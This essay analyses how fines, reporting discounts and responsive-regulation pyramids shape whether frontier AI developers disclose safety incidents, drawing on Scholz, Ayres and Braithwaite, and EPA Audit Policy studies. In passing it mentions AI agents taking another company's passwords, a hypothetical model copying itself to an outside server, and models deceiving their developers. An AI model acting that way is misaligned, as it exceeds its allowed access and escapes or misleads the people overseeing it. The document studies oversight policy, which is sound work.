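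Suppose a regulator fines a company $3 million for a problem the company reports and $20 million for one the regulator finds itself. A company that finds a problem and keeps quiet expects to lose $6 million, so it will report or repair the problem instead. A company that hasn't looked expects to lose $3 million, so it gains by searching for any problem it could repair for less. Here the reporting discount encourages companies both to search for problems and to report them.

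The fine can also depend on how the regulator found out. In the same example, a revealing internal document exposes 70% of the caught companies that had been investigating themselves, against 20% of the caught companies that had not. Such a document therefore suggests that the company was looking for problems, and Pfaff and Sanchirico would lower the fine when one turns up. They would set the fine at eight times the harm without a document and a third of the harm with one, although the article's sums balance only if the lower fine is one and a third times the harm. Most people would instinctively do the opposite, because a memo proving that a company knew about a danger usually makes its conduct look worse. That instinct has some merit, but developers who expect their monitoring logs to become the main evidence against them have a reason to log less.

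The state reporting deadlines don't encourage companies to look for past incidents. In California, a developer that never looks through its old test records doesn't discover any incidents in them and so owes no report. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois doesn't make a company collect evidence either.

Disclosure is an imperfect measure of a company's effort. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might report its milder violations to earn goodwill and divert attention from the serious ones. They also doubt that the regulator saves as much as Kaplow and Shavell's model implies. Even if every company reports, the regulator must keep inspectors ready, because a reduced penalty for reporting gives companies little reason to report unless they could otherwise be caught. It must also inspect companies that reasonably decided not to investigate themselves and so have nothing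 to report.

Self-reporting can also get the harm fixed. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999), firms that hide a violation clean it up only if the authorities catch them, whereas firms that report always clean up. Stafford points out that this can justify a reporting scheme even if it saves the regulator no money. Work by Anthony Heyes, summarized by Cohen, suggests that one reason firms delay cleaning up a hidden spill is that the cleanup can alert the authorities. Heyes would cut the penalty for reported pollution most where the pollutant lingers, because early action is most valuable there. Stolen credentials and copied model weights linger in a similar way. A developer hiding an incident can quietly repair its own monitoring, but it can't warn the company whose passwords its agents took without revealing what happened.

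A duty to fix the problem makes reporting more expensive. In the earlier example, with a $1 million fine, a one-in-five chance of detection and no publicity effects, a company would accept a reporting fine of up to $200,000. If reporting also requires a $100,000 repair, which a silent company makes only if caught, that maximum drops to $120,000. If the repair costs more than $250,000, the company won't report even if the reporting fine is zero. A regulator that insists on immediate and complete repair may therefore hear least about the problems that are most expensive to repair.

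### Does it help to make reporting compulsory?

Frontier AI laws require companies to report the incidents that the laws define. Arun Malik's 1993 model compares enforcement with and without a duty to report. According to Cohen, Malik found that for a given level of effort by firms, the duty lets the regulator audit less often but makes it impose penalties more often, because honest firms report violations that it would have missed.

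In Malik's model, compulsory reporting saves money if monitoring is expensive, the highest possible fine is low, or society wants a high level of care. It tends to add costs if penalties are expensive to collect or the regulator's own monitoring is very accurate. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2007) explain in *Optimal Monitoring to Implement Clean Technologies When Pollution Is Random* that Malik also allowed for inspectors who make mistakes in both directions, so the result doesn't depend on perfect audits. Kaplow and Shavell reach a similar condition for the cost of processing reports and payments. With a one-in-five chance of examination, reporting saves money only if examining a company costs more than four times as much as handling a payment.

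Frontier AI looks like a good candidate on most of these counts. Outsiders find it very hard to monitor a laboratory's internal tests, American fines are low, and the possible harm is severe. The exception is that collecting a penalty requires a lawsuit. A regulator could avoid most of that expense by not seeking a penalty for every incident.

Malik's result concerns the regulator's costs, however. A company with a large collateral cost may still prefer to break the reporting duty, because in money terms the duty affects its choice only through the penalty for silence. In the example with $5 million of collateral cost, adding California's maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report raises the expected loss from silence from $1.2 million to $1.4 million, while a public report still costs $5 million. A low cap on penalties makes self-reporting more useful to the regulator, but it also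 weakens the threat against companies that stay silent.

### Where the assumptions fail

Companies often obey rules even when, by this arithmetic, they would gain by breaking them. Cohen reports that the median administrative fine from the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1995 was between $5,000 and $10,000, yet pulp and paper mills had complied about 75% of the time in the mid-1980s. Government auditors suspected that official compliance figures were too high, but fines of that size would hardly explain even a much lower rate. Some managers think they ought to obey the law. A legal duty to report may therefore produce more reports than its penalty alone would, though it would be unwise to rely on this when a report could cost the company many times the fine.

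The model also treats a company as a single rational person. An engineer who ignored an alarm may lose their job over a report that would save the company money, and the executives who would gain from reporting may never hear about the alarm. A discount has no effect on people who don't know they have anything to report, as may have been the case at OpenAI in early July. Cohen's own research with Cindy Alexander suggests that many environmental violations at large listed companies come from negligence or shirking employees rather than deliberate policy. If so, rules that protect and reward staff who speak up may matter more than the size of the company's fine.

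Nobody knows *p* exactly, and mistakes about it can help or hurt the regulator. Cohen cites survey evidence that small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimated their chance of a government inspection, which would make them more willing to report. A frontier developer can probably estimate *p* better, because it knows whether an outside victim could have noticed the incident, how many employees saw it and what the logs contain. The regulator knows none of this, so it can't easily set the right discount for each case.

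If the regulator charges everyone who reports the same $200,000, and collateral cost is negligible, companies will report the incidents that had more than a one-in-five chance of detection and hide the rest. The regulator then learns mainly about the incidents it was most likely to discover anyway. Stafford describes later work by Innes that finds some value even in this, because once the companies that are easily caught have reported, the regulator can raise the fine for the others without punishing anyone too heavily. A company can also lower *p* by hiding evidence, and Innes shows that a good reporting scheme reduces the effort companies put into this.

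The most clearly false assumption is that a regulator can set fines freely. Legislatures cap them, and a start-up with $3 million in the bank can't pay a $20 million penalty. The regulator has even less control over collateral cost. California can forgive its own fine, but it can't stop Alabama from issuing a subpoena or a customer from leaving. Without any promise of reporting credit, a developer in the American states has to guess *f* as well as the chance of detection, and a cautious developer will guess high.

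## What is responsive regulation, and how well has it held up in tests?

A reporting discount applies to one incident at a time, but a regulator and a frontier developer will deal with each other for years, and each can respond to how the other behaved last time. Responsive regulation is the theory that a regulator should start with persuasion and use harsher measures only if the company does not respond. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls its best-known version arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years. Researchers who tested it have found only patchy support.

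### A repeated game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by exploiting the other, but both are worse off when both do so than when neither does. In each round, the company either complies in good faith or evades the rules. The agency either cooperates, by overlooking trivial breaches and accepting sensible alternatives to the legal requirements, or punishes, by enforcing every rule to the letter. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are the usual textbook ones, with the company's first.

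| | Agency cooperates | Agency punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An example from Scholz shows why the agency does best by punishing a company that complies. A California manufacturer persuaded its local air pollution agency that a thicker oil would reduce emissions more than the scrubber the law required. Once the company had paid for the change, the agency could have insisted on the scrubber as well and had the benefit of both. The company could have exaggerated how much the oil would achieve. Each side worried that the other would take advantage of it. The company reported its progress in formal letters, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

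If the two meet only once, the company should evade. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the agency cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the agency punishes. The agency has the same payoffs and should punish, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. In another California district, a company and an agency fought in court over a similar rule. By Scholz's rough figures, they achieved a reduction of 75 tons a year for $3 million, compared with 100 tons for $2 million where the two sides had cooperated.

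Repeated meetings make cooperation possible. Suppose the agency plays "tit for tat", cooperating in the first round and then copying the company's previous move. A company that evades gains 2 points now but faces punishment in the next round. It has to comply during that round, and earn nothing, before the agency will cooperate again.

Whether a company gains by evading depends on how much it cares about the next round. Let *w* be the weight it gives to a payoff one round away, which combines the interest rate with the chance of another round. Against a tit-for-tat agency, a company that always complies earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). One that alternates between evading and complying earns 5/(1 − *w*²), and one that always evades earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

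| Weight on the next round | Always comply | Alternate | Always evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.67 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |

The company does better by complying once *w* exceeds two-thirds, which is the gain from one evasion (5 − 3) divided by what the company gives up when it complies through a round of punishment (3 − 0). Scholz adds a condition for a company that reconsiders its strategy just after evading, but with these payoffs it requires a *w* of only one-quarter.

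With the dollar figures from Scholz's pollution example, the threshold is 0.5. Scholz assumed a 20% annual cost of capital, took 0.8 as a typical company's weight, and concluded that all but the most hard-pressed companies would cooperate. The 0.8 figure applies if a round lasts a year. If the agency and the company met only every second year, the weight would fall to 0.64, which is still above 0.5 but too low for the payoffs in the table.

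The model also assumes that each side knows what the other did by the end of each round, but a frontier AI regulator often won't. An evasion that the agency misses draws no response, so if the agency notices a fraction *p* of evasions, the condition becomes *w* × *p* > 2/3. At a weight of 0.8, it would have to notice more than five in six evasions. If it noticed one in five, the company would do better by evading however much it cared about the future. Harsher punishment can make up for this, but each round of punishment would have to take about ten more points from the company than it does in the table, over three times what the company gets from a round of cooperation.

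Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, describe a severe detection problem in English sea fishing, where the quota system relies heavily on boats reporting their own catches. Inspectors see only a small proportion of vessels and landings, under-reporting is extensive, and nobody can determine how many breaches go unnoticed. Baldwin and Black criticize responsive regulation for offering regulators little help with detection, and the arithmetic above suggests that this is a serious gap.

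### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) adopted Scholz's conclusion and gave the agency more than two moves. Its enforcement pyramid ranks a regulator's measures from persuasion at the base, which is used often, to closure or withdrawal at the top, which is used rarely. In the book's main example, a regulator that fails to persuade a company sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's license, then revokes it. An escalation is a move to a harsher measure after a milder one has failed or a company has repeated a violation.

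The upper steps are meant to make persuasion work. A company can safely ignore a regulator that can only ask. It can also ignore one that can only shut it down, because nobody expects a regulator to take a television station off the air over a minor breach. Ayres and Braithwaite compare the second kind of regulator to a country with nuclear weapons and no army. With several steps between asking and closure, the regulator always has a response it could plausibly use, and a company that can live with the present penalty has to think about the next one.

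Escalation also discourages stalling. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, Langbein and Kerwin had shown that a company may rationally delay compliance even when compliance is worth its cost, because it saves money in the meantime and may negotiate an easier deal. Delay stops being rational if penalties and inspections keep increasing until the company complies.

Ayres and Braithwaite go further and predict that the harsher a regulator's ultimate sanction is, the less often it will need to punish anyone. They point to a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used. The central bank could take over other banks, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the data can't show whether these agencies achieved more than the others, as Ayres and Braithwaite concede, and a regulator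 that never uses its powers may simply be timid. Braithwaite (2005) also acknowledges in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* that severe powers are costly to maintain.

A regulator should come back down the pyramid when a company reforms. In Scholz's game, a company that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to start complying. Ayres and Braithwaite also think forgiveness builds a lasting commitment to the rules. They borrow the political theorist Robert Goodin's advice to get even within an episode, forgive between episodes, and never forget what one has learned. Australian nursing home inspectors worked roughly this way. They negotiated a plan of action with the home, sometimes checked on it over the next month or two, and then left the home alone until the next inspection a year or two later.

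Persuasion at the base is a kind of forbearance, in which a regulator chooses not to use a power it has against a known problem. Unlike plain leniency, it is conditional. The regulator has told the company what to fix and by when, and both know what happens if the company doesn't.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe another pyramid for whole industries. A government first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them when the companies don't. Detailed government rules come last. California's SB 53 resembles the middle step, except that the state enforces a developer's framework without first approving it.

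### One opening move for every kind of company

Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections, and he believed that companies cared about more than money. Some managers weighed the financial costs and benefits of obeying the rules. Others wanted to do the right thing, and often did it even when it was expensive and they faced almost no legal risk if they didn't. Some broke rules because they were incompetent, and a few resented the government so much that they let it close them down rather than obey.

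The pyramid has a response for each of them. Persuasion is usually enough for the willing, and fines deter the calculating. Incompetent managers need expert advice, and only the loss of a license will stop someone who doesn't respond to persuasion or fines. The regulator seldom knows at first which type it is facing, and the same manager may be public-spirited one month and calculating the next. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend that the regulator start with persuasion, at the base of the pyramid, for every company and choose its next step based on how the company responds.

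Starting with punishment can turn a willing company into a hostile one. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an honest taxpayer who misreads a rule and claims too large a deduction. If the auditor treats him as a cheat, he stops trying to understand the rule and tries to win. If the auditor assumes an honest mistake, the taxpayer will probably apologize and pay. Relying only on persuasion also has a drawback, because willing companies notice when others get away with breaking the rules. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, thought that about 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would always try to evade it. The other 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish that 5% was convincing. These numbers are one official's impression, but Scholz relies on them, as do Ayres and Braithwaite.

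A friendly inspector also learns more. In coal mines, safety directors would privately point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask the inspector to insist on the repair. Inspectors who behaved like police heard much less. Safety staff at an AI developer could be a similar source, since they may want a stronger monitoring system but lack the authority to get it. They would have little reason to approach a regulator that never punished anyone, because head office could ignore its demands.

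Ayres and Braithwaite make an exception for one-off encounters, accepting that persuasion will fail with a calculating offender whom the regulator will never meet again. This matters little in frontier AI, where a few companies will face the same authorities repeatedly.

### Capture, and a third party at the table

Dealing repeatedly with the same few companies also makes a regulator vulnerable to capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, those that rarely prosecuted tended to regulate few companies in a single industry, send the same inspectors back, and recruit many of those inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that this pattern could be evidence of healthy cooperation or of capture. A frontier AI regulator would oversee few companies and would probably have to hire from them to get the expertise it needs.

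The usual precautions against regulatory capture, such as rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose "tripartism", in which a public-interest group sees all the information the regulator has, joins its negotiations with the company, and has the same right to sue. Most Australian states had moved toward this in workplace safety, where elected union representatives could accompany the inspector and challenge a decision not to prosecute. The group might itself be captured, so rival groups must be able to compete for its place.

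Baldwin and Black report several doubts about this. Groups could become "shadow regulators", people would dispute whom they represent, and three-way negotiations could end in gridlock. Incident reports pose a further problem because a company will write less freely if an advocacy group with the power to sue is going to read them. The American state laws firmly favor confidentiality.

### What the tests found

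Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, examined whether the threat of punishment affects compliance at all. Australia had introduced 31 national standards for nursing homes in 1987 after a series of scandals. The researchers interviewed the chief executives of 410 homes, asking how likely the government was to find out if a home continually failed six standards, how likely each sanction was if the home had not fixed the failures within a year, and how much each sanction would hurt. They then compared the answers with the homes' compliance, both as the executives described it and as inspectors recorded it.

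Executives who thought detection was likely complied somewhat better, though the evidence for this was only partial. Their beliefs about how likely or severe punishment would be made no difference. Deterrence was also no stronger for owners, for profit-making homes, or for executives who said they thought more about sanctions. The homes averaged about 40 employees and the chief executive ran nearly everything, so a threat aimed at the chief executive should have had a good chance of working. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), a follow-up using panel data, again found partial support for the claim that executives comply better when they think detection is likely.

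This counts against a theory that depends on fear of a severe final sanction, but doesn't refute it. Every home faced much the same sanctions, so the study compares managers who perceived them differently and doesn't show how managers would have behaved without them. Some of the executives also admitted guessing at the probabilities, which could hide a real effect. Still, detection mattered more than severity, as it did in the game above. That fits the economic case for putting detection ahead of higher fines, although nursing homes are very different from AI laboratories.

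*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) tested escalation more directly. The study asked Australian businesses how the competition regulator had reacted to them during investigations and how they had reacted to the regulator. It distinguished a tit-for-tat version of the theory from a "restorative justice" version, which puts more weight on dialogue and repairing harm. It found little tit for tat. Where tit for tat did occur, there was a small amount of evidence that it improved companies' behavior and none that it changed their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that restorative treatment improved attitudes, but none that it improved behavior.

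Perhaps the most important of these results is that tit for tat was rare. Regulators were not doing what the theory recommends, even in the country where much of it was developed, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if they did. In separate work on the same regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that the minority of businesses that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes toward it. Seeing it as a threat had some influence, but only on behavior. These are the companies' own perceptions, so the link may partly exist because companies that already comply find the regulator fairer.

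*Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* (Harris, 2007) also supports the emphasis on fair treatment. It surveyed 652 tax offenders to test Braithwaite's related theory that offenders do better when the authorities condemn the act and accept the person back than when they stigmatize the person. How offenders felt during enforcement was in line with the theory's predictions.

The most recent evidence goes against starting with persuasion. *Sending a Message* (2025) reports a field experiment with the US Environmental Protection Agency that compared punitive messages with more positive, cooperative ones as ways to get building contractors to certify that they followed safety rules for lead paint. The punitive message increased compliance the most overall, even though the agency put no new resources into enforcement. Because it is an experiment, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys.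 But the agency had barely enforced the rule before, so contractors had little experience to help them judge either a threat or a friendly request from it. By contrast, an AI developer that talks to its regulator every month would soon learn whether the regulator acts on its threats.

None of these studies tracked companies through every step of the enforcement pyramid and compared them with similar companies under a different policy. They offer stronger evidence for detection and fair treatment than for the pyramid's order of steps.

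### Objections and replies

Under a pyramid, two companies that commit the same breach can receive different penalties because one was more cooperative. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, as reported by Baldwin and Black, objects that a company could cause widespread harm and receive a light penalty by cooperating, while a minor offender who argues is treated severely. Published guidelines would make the differences more predictable, though Baldwin and Black worry that they would also make regulators rigid. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on maximum penalties set by law and on appeals to independent courts. These protect companies from the worst abuses but don't answer Yeung's objection, because unequal treatment of equal harms is a deliberate part of the theory. A regulator could partly answer it by setting a range of penalties based on the seriousness of the breach, then using cooperation to decide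 where a company falls within that range.

Escalation can also provoke the resistance it is meant to overcome. Companies that resent a regulator share legal tactics, and Baldwin and Black note that once punishment has soured relations, a regulator will find it hard to return to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite agree that punishment can provoke resistance, but they blame the way regulators use it. They criticize the US workplace safety agency, whose inspectors constantly handed out petty fines with no serious sanction behind them, which annoyed companies without deterring them. They argue that regulators should punish rarely, after plenty of warning, and severely enough to matter.

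That advice assumes that the regulator has political backing. In *The "Compliance" Trap*, Parker (2006) studied Australia's enforcement of its law against cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up a market. Fines alone often fail to create commitment to a law, so a responsive regulator also tells offenders that they have done something wrong. But the idea that cartels were a serious moral matter had little political support. Without that support, businesses are likely to find the regulator's message unfair, and the biggest may lobby to cut the regulator's powers. The trap is that most regulators will then avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively.

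Frontier AI regulators could fall into it. Legislators in California and New York cut their maximum fines before the laws took effect, and several bills in Congress would override state law. But 15 state attorneys general were willing to confront OpenAI in public, so political support may be stronger for punishing a notorious incident than for routine enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that a regulator can gain a lot of authority from one famous case in which it has the political support to use its harshest powers. In AI this could backfire if the incident is famous because the company disclosed it, since other companies would learn to disclose less.

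Baldwin and Black raise the more practical objection that a regulator may lack the information to tell how a company is really responding. Poor compliance after a warning might come from defiance, confusion or competitive pressure, and each calls for a different response. If a regulator already knows that most offenders in an industry ignore advice, starting with advice wastes time. Braithwaite has since moved partway toward this view. He would have regulators negotiate first, but assess the company's motives and capacity when deciding whether to escalate. The original theory also partly answers the objection, because it requires the regulator to observe only whether the company fixed the problem. That answer is weaker for AI, because checking whether a developer has repaired its internal monitoring may be as hard as finding the original fault.

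Regulators' signals can also confuse companies. Baldwin and Black studied seven areas of British environmental and agricultural enforcement in 2005 and found that several bodies often shared responsibility for the same rules. A company that hears from all of them may not know whose demands matter. OpenAI was in a similar position after the Hugging Face break-in, when no single state could credibly promise to cooperate if OpenAI did.

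The strongest objection to responsive regulation for AI is that a company's first offense may be a catastrophe. Baldwin and Black argue that gradual escalation may be inappropriate for potentially catastrophic risks, and that the regulator may need to go straight to the higher levels. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, describes starting at the base as a presumption, so a regulator can override it when the danger is great enough. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the regulator to decide in advance how much danger is enough, which is difficult for a technology whose worst failures have not happened yet.

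The regulator can avoid part of the difficulty by separating the decision to stop a danger from the decision to punish the developer. Suppose a developer reports that a model has copied itself to an outside server. If the regulator has the power, it can require the developer to suspend the model that afternoon and still start with a conversation when it considers penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite put shutdown near the top of their pyramid because it hurts the company, but a short suspension to contain a risk needn't imply that the company did anything wrong.

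### What a self-report is evidence of

Scholz defined cooperation as doing more than a self-interested company would do if it faced an agency bent on punishment. By that definition, voluntarily disclosing an incident nobody else would have found is a strong sign of cooperation. Filing a report that the law requires is a weaker sign, because the company also avoids a penalty by doing so. Reporting something that is about to become public anyway is hardly a sign at all.

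Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all developers are cooperative and report 90% of their incidents, while the other half report only the 30% that they expect to leak. A report then raises the chance that the developer is cooperative from 50% to 75%. If the incident was certain to leak, the chance stays at about 50%, because both kinds of developer would have reported it at about the same rate. Discovering that a developer hid an incident is stronger evidence of bad faith than a report is of good faith. It lowers the chance that the developer is cooperative from 50% to 12.5%, assuming that hidden incidents are equally likely to surface for both kinds of developer.

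For a regulator playing tit for tat, a self-report is a reason to begin at the base of the enforcement pyramid. If the regulator responds to a candid report with the largest penalty it can obtain, it does what Scholz's manufacturer feared, and the company will remember that when the next incident occurs. The regulator can instead ask for a full account, agree on repairs and a deadline, and escalate if the account proves incomplete or the repairs aren't done.

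Reporting credit can be hard to fit into responsive regulation. Braithwaite argues in *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) that punishment is more useful in regulation than reward, and that rewards in the middle of the pyramid create moral hazard, since a company may hold out to be bought off. A regulator that offers credit only after it has begun to threaten penalties would have this problem. Kaplow and Shavell's proposed discount, which shrinks as evidence builds up, avoids it because the company gains nothing by holding out.

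The hardest case is a developer that keeps reporting problems without fixing them, such as one that reports the same monitoring failure three times. Under responsive regulation, the regulator should escalate because the failure remains unfixed, but should not penalize the developer for reporting it. The developer may not see the difference, since its own reports revealed the pattern, and it will be tempted to hide the fourth failure unless it expects to be punished considerably more for hiding it.

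## What made polluters report their own violations?

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered to cut or waive penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Roughly 28,000 facilities had taken up the offer by 2020, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. With that many cases, researchers could compare facilities that reported violations with those that didn't. Their studies provide fairly good evidence that inspections prompt facilities to report. They provide much less evidence about dangerous incidents, partly because the EPA's offer excludes them.

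### The offer

The EPA was responding to complaints from companies that, like Coors, had faced large fines for problems they had found themselves. Some states had already passed privilege or immunity laws. A privilege law keeps a company's audit documents out of court, and an immunity law spares the company a penalty for violations it reports. By August 2001, 25 states had a privilege law and 21 had an immunity law, according to an EPA list in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004). The EPA thought such laws went much too far. It called them "secrecy and amnesty" policies and threatened to take regulatory authority away from states that adopted them.

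The EPA's own Audit Policy is narrower. Federal environmental penalties generally have a "gravity" part, based on how serious the violation was, and an "economic benefit" part, which takes back what the company saved by not complying. According to the EPA, a company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays no gravity penalty. A company that meets the other eight but found the violation by chance, rather than through an audit or a compliance system, pays a quarter of the gravity penalty.

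The company must have found the violation voluntarily, so violations found through legally required monitoring don't qualify. It must tell the EPA in writing within 21 days of when any employee first has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. It must come forward before a regulator would probably have learned of the violation through its own investigation or from a third party. In most cases, it must correct the violation within 60 days of discovering it. It must also take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency.

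The other two conditions exclude certain violations. A company gets no credit if it committed the same or a closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, or if the violation is part of a pattern across its facilities in the past five years. It also gets no credit for a violation that caused serious actual harm, may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, or broke the terms of an order or settlement.

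The EPA keeps the right to collect the economic benefit of a violation but rarely does. It had sought that money in fewer than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*. It also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the conditions, and not to routinely request audit reports. Industry critics complained that the policy was only guidance for EPA staff and that companies could not enforce it.

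The policy was still in force on these terms in 2026. The main change has been an online portal, which the EPA opened in 2015 to process routine disclosures automatically because it was struggling to resolve so many of them promptly.

A frontier AI regulator that copied the policy word for word would give developers very little credit for reporting the incidents it most wants to hear about. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident in the state laws require actual harm, so a developer reporting one would often get no credit for any violation behind it. The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, might well count as an imminent danger and so get no credit either. Credit would mostly go to near misses and paperwork violations, such as publishing a safety framework late.

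### Who came forward

The EPA made the same offer to facilities all over the country, so the offer alone can't explain why some accepted it and others didn't. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report a violation if they had recently had an inspection or an enforcement action, or if the EPA had targeted them through a "compliance incentive program".

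In these programs, the EPA asks companies in a particular industry or region to audit themselves and report what they find, and often warns that those who decline are more likely to be inspected. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, quote its letter to small steel mills, which offered them a chance to comply before the EPA and the states "begin increased inspections".

*Coerced Confessions* also used the differences between state laws and found that immunity for disclosed violations had some effect on reporting, but privilege for audit documents had none. One plausible reason is that privilege protects a company that audits itself equally well whether or not it reports what it finds. Privilege may encourage companies to look for problems, but it gives them no reason to tell the regulator.

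Part of the link between inspections and reports could be misleading, because inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble and facilities with more violations have more to disclose. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) reduced this problem by studying only companies that had violated the Clean Air Act. They compared companies that disclosed their violations with companies whose violations regulators had uncovered. Disclosure was more common in industries and regions with many inspections. More inspections alone should have had the opposite effect, because regulators would uncover a larger share of the violations themselves. The most likely explanation is that companies in those industries and regions expected to be caught.

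The evidence above concerns voluntary disclosure, whereas the frontier AI laws make reporting compulsory. But Toffel and Short cite two studies from the 1990s which found that recently inspected firms were also more likely to obey rules requiring them to report their own pollution and violations. Compulsory reporting therefore seems to need inspections too. American frontier developers face little inspection so far.

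### What they reported

The EPA used to cite the number of disclosures as proof that its Audit Policy worked. Pfaff and Sanchirico looked at what companies were disclosing. They compared the files of 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which covered about 3,400 violations, with more than 20,000 violations that the EPA had pursued in the ordinary way, through its own administrative process or in court.

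| | Audit Policy | Administrative cases | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| Violations of the community right-to-know law | 72.2% | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Violations of the Clean Water Act | 6.6% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| Violations of the Clean Air Act | 0.2% | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| Average fine per violation, before any credit | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

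The telephone company GTE is typical. It disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. In 511 of them it had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid, and in the other 89 it had no plan for diesel fuel spills. Ten more telecommunications companies then settled 1,300 similar violations. A few large cases like these account for a big share of the total, but the pattern holds when each case counts only once.

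Paperwork violations can be serious. The most commonly disclosed one was a failure to tell local authorities about hazardous substances, and firefighters can die if they don't know what is stored in a burning building. Fines take into account how serious each violation was, so they offer a rough check on whether the disclosed violations were minor. They were mostly lower in the Audit Policy cases, even among violations of the same section of the same law.

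Companies that came forward mostly confessed to missing paperwork and rarely to pollution. A small reduction in fines could explain why few companies came forward, but not this pattern, which Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest may result from the structure of the penalty. If the EPA waives only the gravity part, a company that reports still pays the economic benefit, so it gains by reporting only when its chance of being caught is larger than the economic benefit's share of the fine. GTE's gravity penalty was $2.38 million and its economic benefit only $52,264, about 2% of the total, so it gained by reporting as long as it saw more than a 2% chance of being caught. A factory that had saved a lot of money by not installing a filter might find that half its fine was economic benefit, and it would gain by reporting only if it thought the chance of detection was above 50%.

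Later experience makes this explanation look weaker. Over half of the disclosures made through the online portal still concerned the right-to-know law, according to Winston & Strawn, even though the EPA almost never asked for the economic benefit. Companies may not have trusted the EPA to keep waiving the money, or the EPA may have waived it so readily because the sums were small in the cases it saw.

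The risk of lawsuits may explain more. Private citizens generally can't sue a company over a reporting failure it has disclosed and corrected, but an admission of illegal emissions is more likely to support a claim for damages. The EPA's offer doesn't protect companies from such claims.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also repeat their worry that companies disclose small violations as a distraction, and add that missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than a leak. They had no data to decide between these explanations. They also omit the policy's own exclusions, which must account for some of the pattern. The EPA offered no credit for violations that had caused serious harm, and companies disclosed few of them.

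Companies' reports of their own minor violations can still be useful if they free inspectors to pursue major ones. But processing these reports can also take staff time away from that work, and the backlog that led the EPA to automate its system suggests that it did.

### Did the companies that reported behave better afterwards?

A disclosure about batteries could still be a sign that a company has started to take the rules seriously. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tested this with facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched each facility that disclosed a violation with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They then compared how the two groups changed over the next five years.

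The researchers measured performance by the number of "one-time releases", meaning toxic emissions from events outside normal operations, such as a ruptured tank. An audit that finds a corroded tank or an untrained operator should prevent some of these. They also counted inspections, to see whether regulators treated polluters that reported their own violations differently.

| Change after disclosure, relative to matched facilities | All disclosers | Clean record | Recent violations or enforcement |
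|---|---|---|---|
| One-time toxic releases per year | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Inspections per year | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No significant change |

Facilities that already had clean records had fewer accidents after disclosing, and regulators inspected them less. The working paper found no good evidence of either change at facilities with recent violations. Disclosure could still have had a small effect on accidents at those facilities, because the difference between the two groups was only borderline significant.

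*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the published version, gives a simpler and more favorable account than the working paper. Its abstract reports that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that disclosed violations, and that these companies improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. It concludes that the lighter treatment appears to have been warranted, but does not mention the split between companies with clean and poor records. A regulator who relied on the abstract alone might relax inspections for every company that reports, which the working paper gives little reason to do.

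Compliance is the less convincing of the two measures. In the 2007 draft, the odds that an inspection would find no violations rose by 70% after a facility disclosed. About 85% of inspections already found none, so for an average facility the chance would rise to about 91%. Toffel and Short point out that the facilities may have improved, or that inspectors may have become more forgiving toward a company that had been open with them. Accidental releases are better evidence because they don't depend on how lenient an inspector is. Facilities report those themselves, but a company that has just admitted to poor reporting is more likely to start reporting its releases fully than to begin hiding them.

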